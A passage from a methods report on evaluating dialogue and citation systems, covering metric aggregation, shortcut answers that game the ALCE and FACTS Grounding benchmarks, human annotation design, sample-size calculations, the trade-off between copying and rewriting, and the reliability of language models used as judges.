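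With a threshold, gains on other scores cannot make up for a score below the minimum. However, two nearly identical systems can fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the minimum should allow for sampling error. The team should set it before seeing the results. With 500 replies, a share of .80 has a 95% margin of about ±.035, so a drop of one percentage point could easily be due to chance. A threshold also gives no reason to do better than the minimum, and repeated optimisation may push a system down to it.

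The last row of the table applies an eligibility check: a reply earns credit for support only if it also answers the user. Unlike the other rules, it works on individual replies. The new system can't score above .68 however well supported its replies are, because only 68% of them answer the user. RARR's preservation score similarly gives zero to a revision that changes the text's purpose.

Cheng and colleagues use this kind of joint test for questions about images. A response counts as accurate only if it includes the essential facts that people listed in advance and contradicts nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7% of cases and avoided contradictions in 58.8%. These figures average 63.3%, but only 46.9% of its responses did both.

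A reasonable rule for a dialogue system is to use the share of replies that are both supported and responsive as the main score, and to limit how much copying, length and refusals may change. A system that exceeds a limit need not be rejected. For example, copying might have risen because more users asked for exact instructions, which someone can check by reading the replies.

### Shortcut answers in ALCE

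ALCE reports separate scores for fluency, correctness and citation quality. It measures fluency with MAUVE, which compares the overall distribution of the system's answers with that of human answers. Correctness is the share of expected answers that appear in the response. Citation quality is measured by recall and precision, and precision falls when a system cites passages that a sentence doesn't need.

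Gao, Yen and colleagues tested two shortcuts against these scores. One returned the top retrieved passage and cited it, and the other returned only the passage's first two sentences. The last two columns below are new calculations from the four published scores.

| Answer | Fluency | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
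| ChatGPT | 66.6 | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 | 63.3 | 59.6 |
| Whole top passage | 20.8 | 35.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 63.7 | 41.4 |
| First two sentences | 67.2 | 18.9 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 70.9 | 45.4 |

ChatGPT's citation precision is 72.5 in the main results but 63.0 in the published table of shortcuts. Even using the higher figure, as this report does, a plain average ranks both shortcuts above ChatGPT. The harmonic mean ranks them well below it because each shortcut has one very low score. Requiring at least 50 for fluency and 30 for correctness would also put them below ChatGPT.

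The protection depends on keeping all the scores. Fluency is the only score that clearly exposes pasting in a whole passage, largely because the passage is longer than a human answer. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) leaves MAUVE, the fluency score, out of its main results because it is unstable and sensitive to length. That criticism is fair, but without a replacement, a model that pastes in a passage loses only five points of correctness and gains over 25 points on each citation score. The same paper adds a precision score for questions with a list of answers, to catch models that name extra items to raise the chance that some are right.

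*FineRef* (2026) still uses ALCE, with MAUVE, and adds a score for correct information that the retrieved passages support, which excludes anything the model recalled without that support. It also adds ROUGE-L, which Gao, Yen and colleagues had rejected as easy to game. On ELI5, a copied passage scored 19.1 on ROUGE-L, close to ChatGPT's 20.6. On Gao, Yen and colleagues' own measure, the share of key claims covered, the passage scored 3.0 and ChatGPT scored 12.0.

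### The eligibility check in FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the eligibility check in its scoring. The benchmark has 1,719 human-written requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document. A response counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support.

This all-or-nothing standard strongly favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported, a response with five claims passes 90% of the time, and one with twenty passes 67% of the time. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the main reasons a company's revenue fell. The response "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is fully supported but doesn't help the user.

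Three language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, therefore first judge whether the response adequately addresses the request. If all three judge it inadequate, the response is ineligible and counts as inaccurate, however well supported it is. The same models also judge whether the response is supported, and the final score is the average of their results.

Jacovi and colleagues report that disqualification lowered scores by 1% to 5%. The averages in their tables fell slightly less, by between 0.4 points for OpenAI's o1-preview and 2.9 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from 85.8 to 82.9 and lost first place to Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, which dropped from 85.6 to 83.6.

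The small effect doesn't prove that few responses were evasive. In a test on 450 labelled responses, each judge appears to have missed between 63% and 81% of the ineligible ones, and requiring all three to agree that a response is ineligible misses even more. Jacovi and colleagues chose this lenient rule so that the benchmark would mainly measure support and exclude only the worst responses. As far as the results show, nobody had tuned the tested models to this score, and a model trained on it would be more likely to give vague responses. A team that optimises its own system needs a stricter check, and human labels to measure how many evasive responses that check misses.

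The second version, which Cheng and colleagues described in December 2025, keeps the requests and the rule that ineligible responses count as inaccurate. It replaces the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revises the instructions for judging support. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. The new judges still make many errors in identifying unsupported responses, with F1 values of about 0.46 and 0.50 for that class on a human-labelled test set.

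FACTS Grounding is now one of four benchmarks in a larger suite. Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, runs the tests and keeps some of the questions private (Google DeepMind, *FACTS Benchmark Suite*, 2025). Keeping questions private makes it harder to tune a model to them, but it doesn't correct any bias in the judges.

The suite's headline score is a plain average of the four accuracies, which can hide a loss in one of them. In the first results, the average rose from 62.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 68.8 for Gemini 3 Pro because of large gains in web search and in answering from memory. Accuracy on the grounding benchmark fell from 74.2 to 69.0, with margins of about two points on each figure. Someone using the headline score to choose a model for a dialogue system that answers from supplied documents would have picked the model that was weaker at grounding. Requiring a grounding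 score of at least 70 would have ruled that model out.

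## Asking readers whether the responses got worse

Automatic checks can show that a system now copies more or refuses more often, but only readers can say whether that matters to them. Human comparisons need as much care as automatic ones, because surface features also sway annotators and small losses in quality are hard to detect with small samples.

### Separate questions for fit and attribution

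If annotators give one overall score, better support can hide a loss of fit, just as it can in a combined metric. It is safer to ask two questions:

- Does this reply respond to what the user has just said?
- Does the evidence support everything the reply states about the world?

The order in which annotators judge a response also matters. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) audited four search engines that answer in prose and cite web pages. Their annotators first rated each response's fluency and helpfulness with its citations hidden. They then removed the sentences that needed no source, and finally read the cited pages and judged whether these supported each remaining sentence.

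Hiding the citations stops them from influencing the helpfulness rating. *Lighthouse* (2026), which describes a digital assistant for exploring civil rights archives, refers to earlier research in which citations significantly raised trust in a chatbot's output, even when they were random. If the finished product will show citations, a separate group can rate the same responses with them visible. The difference between the two groups' ratings shows how much the citations contribute to perceived helpfulness.

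Ratings of fit have a similar weakness. Chiesurin, Dimakopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *The Dangers of trusting Stochastic Parrots*, compared several question-answering systems and found that people preferred and trusted systems that repeated the user's words. They warn that such a system can seem trustworthy while its answer is unfaithful to the source. People also disliked pronouns and ellipsis (leaving out words that the context supplies), although both are normal in conversation. If a new system gets better ratings for fit, it is worth counting how many of the user's words the system repeats.

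### Opinions and small talk

Annotators need a rule for sentences that no source could support. Liu and colleagues required a source for every statement about the outside world, including "The sky is blue", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exempted questions, commands, hypothetical scenarios and statements about the speaker. These exemptions hardly affected their results, because almost every sentence from the search engines needed a source, but they would matter much more in conversation.

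These guidelines also require a source for "The moon landing was staged" but not for "I believe that the moon landing was staged", so a system trained on such judgements could easily learn to put "I believe" in front of unsupported claims. For a dialogue system, it is better to exempt reactions, questions and offers of help, and to judge any claim about the world however the sentence begins. Invented experiences, such as a chatbot's story about its cousin's octopus, can have their own category.

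Replies that contain only small talk should count as "not applicable", not as supported. Suppose 40 of 100 replies are small talk and the evidence supports 45 of the other 60. The attribution rate is 45/60, or 75%. Counting small talk as supported would make it 85%, and the system could raise it further by giving more small-talk replies.

### Paired comparisons and single ratings

Annotators can rate one reply at a time or compare two replies to the same conversation. Comparisons make small differences easier to notice and are less affected by some annotators being stricter than others. But a preference doesn't show why one reply won or whether both were poor. Single ratings score each reply on its own, so a team can compare the scores with a minimum set in advance.

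The two methods work well together. The same annotator reads the old and new replies, answers both questions about each, and then picks the one they would rather have received. The annotator should not know which system wrote which reply, and the replies should appear in random order. Both replies need the same formatting, since a habit such as using bold headings would reveal which system wrote a reply.

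Measuring how long people take to check a reply's citations requires a different arrangement, in which each annotator checks only one version of the reply to a given query. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) did this in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* because anyone who had already read the sources would be faster the second time.

### How many examples

In one of their comparisons, Chawla and colleagues report a standard error of about .017 for each system's specificity rating, from 100 examples. Suppose another team gets the same precision and finds that its new system scores .03 lower. That is 0.12 points on the original five-point scale. The calculation takes three steps:

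1. The standard deviation of the ratings is .017 × √100 = .17.
2. If the ratings of the two systems are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(.017² + .017²) = .024.
3. The drop is .03 / .024 = 1.25 standard errors, and significance at the 5% level requires 1.96.

The drop is therefore within the noise. But a study of this size would detect a true drop of .03 only about one time in four, so the result doesn't show that the responses stayed as good.

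Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. The number of examples for each system is then

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / *d*²,

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. Here this gives 2 × 7.84 × .0289 / .0009, or about 504. Detecting a drop half as large would take four times as many. Attribution also needs more examples, because its standard error was about .022. The same formula gives roughly 840 per system for a difference of .03.

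Fewer conversations are enough if the same annotators rate both systems on the same ones. Some conversations are hard for any system, so the two sets of ratings tend to rise and fall together, and part of the noise cancels out. If their correlation is *r*, the required number is multiplied by (1 − *r*), which gives about 350 conversations for *r* = 0.3, 250 for 0.5 and 150 for 0.7. A pilot study can give a rough value of *r*. Chawla and colleagues' annotators rated every system on the same conversations, but *r* would need to be about 0.6 or higher for a drop of .03 to be significant with 100 conversations.

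These numbers assume one reply from each conversation. Ten turns from the same chat provide less information than ten turns from different chats.

Simple preference comparisons need large samples too. Detecting a true 60–40 split with 80% power takes about 190 pairs, and detecting a 55–45 split takes about 780, not counting ties. Pham and colleagues' human check of whole answers had 75 pairs, and only 34 produced a preference.

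To show that its system did not get worse, a team should decide beforehand what loss it would accept, and then check whether the confidence interval rules out a larger one. Finding no significant difference is not enough. With 504 independent examples per system, the 95% interval is about ±.021. If the observed drop is .005, the interval runs from a drop of .026 to a gain of .016, which rules out a loss of .03. If the observed drop is .015, the interval extends to a drop of .036, so the team needs more data.

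### Agreement between annotators

With a fixed budget, a team can pay for more conversations or for more annotators per conversation. The variance of the average rating is

(*b*² + *w*²/*m*) / *n*,

where *b* is the spread between conversations, *w* is the spread between annotators rating the same reply, *m* is the number of annotators per reply and *n* is the number of conversations. Doubling *n* halves the whole expression, but doubling *m* halves only the second term. If conversations are plentiful, one annotator for each is usually the best value.

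Measuring agreement still requires a smaller set of responses judged by several annotators. Liu and colleagues used one annotator for each response but collected three sets of judgements for a random sample of 250. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether a statement was supported in 82.2% of cases, and on helpfulness in 86.4% after the researchers reduced the five-point scale to three points.

Raw percentages like these can flatter the annotators. In Chawla and colleagues' evaluation, pairs agreed on attribution 85% of the time, but about 86% of all the judgements were "supported". Two people who gave that answer at random 86% of the time would agree in .86² + .14² = 76% of cases. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the annotators fill:

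(.85 − .76) / (1 − .76) ≈ 0.38.

If the two answers had been equally common, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. A low kappa can therefore result from unsupported replies being rare rather than from careless annotation. Adding some clearly unsupported replies to the agreement sample helps to distinguish these two causes.

Reading the replies on which annotators disagree also helps. If the disagreement comes from unclear guidelines, the team can fix them. But some readers may want short answers while others want detail, and an average rating would hide that difference.

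### What readers have preferred

For their search engine audit, Liu and colleagues sent 1,450 queries to each system in February and March 2023. The products have changed greatly since then, so the results are mainly useful for showing how the measures relate to one another. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence, and the BLEU score compares each sentence with the passage that supports it.

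| System | Citation precision | Sentences fully supported by citations | Similarity to source (BLEU) | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 44.1 | 4.34 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 68.7% | 22.3 | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 30.0 | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 28.6 | 4.62 |

Among the four systems, helpfulness was lowest for the one with the most accurate citations and highest for the one with the least accurate. Citation precision had a correlation of −0.96 with helpfulness and 0.80 with similarity to the source. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying from sources explains both correlations. For example, one query asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. The search results were about biological evolution, and Bing Chat copied statements from them that were accurate but irrelevant.

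With only four systems, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.80 about one time in five. The systems also differed in much more than copying. NeevaAI declined nearly 23% of the queries, and YouChat's citations fully supported only 11% of its sentences. Helpfulness varied by less than 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The audit shows that people can like badly sourced answers, but it is weak evidence that copying made the other answers worse.

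Worledge and colleagues tested copying more directly by varying how closely answers followed the same sources. They used 480 queries of four kinds: ordinary web searches, requests to explain something to a third-grader, questions that require combining several facts, and medical questions. Thirty-one annotators rated seven systems. Five of these form a scale:

- **extractive:** a list of source passages;
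- **quoted:** an answer made mostly of marked quotations;
- **paraphrased:** the same information in new words;
- **entailed:** a rewrite that may shorten the sources or draw conclusions from them, but adds nothing;
- **abstractive:** a rewrite that may also add unsourced information.

GPT-4 wrote the quoted answers and then rewrote them into the next three versions. The other two systems were Google Gemini and GPT-4 with citations added after it had written the answer.

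Ratings of usefulness rose as the answers moved away from the sources' wording. Worledge and colleagues report a total rise of over 200%, but ratings on a scale from 1 to 3 can't rise by more than 200%, so the figure must come from a rescaled score and is hard to interpret. Their comparison of individual answers is clearer: when a quoted answer fell short of the top rating for usefulness, the paraphrased version got the top rating 65% of the time and the entailed version 90% of the time. Some of this improvement was likely due to chance, because the comparison starts from answers with low ratings, but that wouldn't explain why the entailed versions did so much better than the paraphrased ones.

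New wording therefore helped less than the freedom to leave things out and draw conclusions. Quoted answers averaged 57 words, paraphrased ones 60 and entailed ones 33. One query asked whether two films had directors from the same country. The quoted answer gave four facts about the films and their directors but no conclusion, while the entailed answer began with "No". Of the low-rated quoted answers to this type of question, 52.5% gave the facts without the conclusion.

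Answers became harder to check as they moved away from the sources. Annotators took over 40% longer to verify a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, and up to three times as long for some of the abstractive answers. The share of sentences fully supported by their citations also fell, to 43% for GPT-4 with added citations and 15% for Gemini. But a system can write in its own words and still cite accurately. When GPT-4 chose its quotations first and wrote from them, 95% to 100% of citations supported at least one claim in their sentence, even in the abstractive version.

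The times are for checking single sentences, so whole quoted answers may be slower to check than they look. One quoted answer about testing blood sugar had nine quotations, while the entailed version had four sentences. Someone checking everything might have finished the entailed version first.

Experts may value support more than crowd workers do. *SpheriCity* (2026) reports that experts using a conversational system for sustainability decisions trusted what they could verify, not what sounded confident. They sometimes trusted more detailed answers less, because the extra detail introduced subtle errors or overgeneralisations. A team building for specialists should therefore recruit specialists as annotators. Worledge and colleagues note that their annotators may have lacked the knowledge to notice a wrong answer, so the ratings reflect how useful an answer seemed.

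### When copying is the better choice

Some researchers train models to copy more. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that a copied sentence is its own evidence, which matters in fields such as medicine, where patients and even doctors may be unable to spot a distorted paraphrase. Like Pham and colleagues, they found that copying was associated with fewer unsupported statements.

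They then used prompts to produce answers that copied heavily, and trained small models on only 365 questions to prefer these to ordinary answers. On FaithEval, a test whose passages contradict well-known facts, their version of Llama-3-8B chose the passage's answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method. With ordinary passages, average accuracy across several models and datasets rose from 90.3% to 95.7%.

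Copying is only part of the explanation. During training, Long and colleagues also added the correct answer to the end of the preferred response and wrong answers to some of the rejected ones. Without this step, accuracy often fell close to that of the untrained model. Copying still contributed, since a version trained on well-supported answers without the extra copying did consistently worse.

The benefit also depends on the evidence. Long and colleagues split a set of biomedical questions by whether experts had easily agreed on the answer.

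| Model | Clear evidence: before → after | Ambiguous evidence: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.5% → 86.9% | 48.9% → 51.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8% → 84.6% | 46.4% → 44.9% |

When no passage states the answer, the model has nothing suitable to copy. Copying more is also not always better. CoCoLex, a rival method, typically copied 99% of its words, but its responses on FaithEval contained the expected answer only 17.9% of the time. Long and colleagues' model copied about 84% of its words, and its responses contained the expected answer 37.2% of the time. The researchers measured fluency and relevance with automatic scores, so their results don't show whether readers liked the answers.

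The choice between copying and rewriting depends on what users do with a reply. Copying makes sense when the exact wording matters, errors would be serious, users check the answer, and a passage already answers the question in language they understand. Worledge and colleagues recommend quotations for lawyers looking for documents and health workers reading patient histories, and free rewriting for brainstorming. The choice is hardest when errors would be serious but the source is unsuitable as it stands, as with medical records that patients need to understand. For these cases they suggest paraphrased or entailed answers, which experts still have to verify.

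A team can test this on its own users with two tasks. In the first, people get replies with their sources, and some of the replies contain a planted error. The team records how many errors people find and how long they take. In the second, people get only the reply and answer the original question. If people find more errors with the copied version and answer the question equally well with either version, copying is the better choice. If users almost never open the sources, the second task should count for more.

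A reply can also do both. For the question about keeping an octopus, it could begin with "Probably not, they usually live only a year or two" and then give the source sentence in quotation marks. The team would need to leave marked quotations out of the copy share, or its limit on copying would penalise a helpful format.

### Language models as annotators

Hundreds of human ratings are expensive, so many teams use a language model instead. Models prompted to judge attribution have known weaknesses, such as favouring facts they learned in training. A model judging overall quality also has to assess tone and how well a response fits the conversation.

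Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judges with a method from educational testing. Item response theory separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. Here the replies take the place of the students, and four versions of the judging prompt take the place of the questions: the original and copies with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. The chance that a judge gives a reply a score of at least *k* is

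P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β*ₖ*))).

θ is the underlying quality of the reply, α is how sharply the judge's scores respond to quality, and β*ₖ* is the quality at which a score of at least *k* becomes as likely as not. Each prompt version has its own α and β, but all versions share the same θ.

Choi and colleagues derive two measures from this model. Reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between replies rather than uncertainty in the estimates, and they require at least 0.7. Prompt sensitivity measures how much the judge's use of the scale varies between the prompt versions, and they accept values up to 0.10.

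On TopicalChat, one of the datasets, reliability for groundedness (whether a reply uses the supplied fact) was 0.70 to 0.73, which is barely acceptable. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick also met the limit on prompt sensitivity, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and both Qwen3 models did not. For coherence, the criterion closest to fit, reliability was higher, at 0.79 to 0.86, but none of the six models met the limit on prompt sensitivity. For understandability, reliability was only 0.34 to 0.53.

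This is partly because groundedness and understandability had only two possible scores, which gives a judge little room to show differences in quality. When Choi and colleagues replaced the three-point scales for other criteria with five-point ones, reliability rose to at least 0.90. They didn't try a finer scale for groundedness.

More detailed instructions made most judges less sensitive to the prompt. Also asking for step-by-step reasoning often reduced sensitivity further, but it made six of the seven judges less reliable on groundedness. GPT-4o's reliability fell from 0.68 to 0.49. So a prompt that improves a judge on one criterion can make it worse on another.

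A judge can score replies consistently and still be wrong, for example if it always prefers verbatim copies. Across the text datasets, correlations between the judges' scores and human scores for individual items were only 0.2 to 0.5. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better, but a team would have to check this on its own replies.

The correlation also shows how much human work a judge can save. If the judge rates thousands of pairs and annotators rate some of them, the team can use the annotators' ratings to correct the judge's average. At best, this reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the judge's and the annotators' ratings of the difference between two replies. The 504 examples calculated earlier would fall to about 380 at *r* = 0.5, but only to about 480 at *r* = 0.2. Cutting the number by four-fifths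 would require a correlation of about 0.9.

Judges are still useful for work that nobody would pay people to do, such as screening dozens of versions or finding replies that may ignore the user. The final comparison needs people if a judge helped to select or train the system, if the automatic scores disagree, or if the expected difference is smaller than the judge's known errors. A team that claims its users trust the replies more, or can check them faster, has to test this on people like those users.
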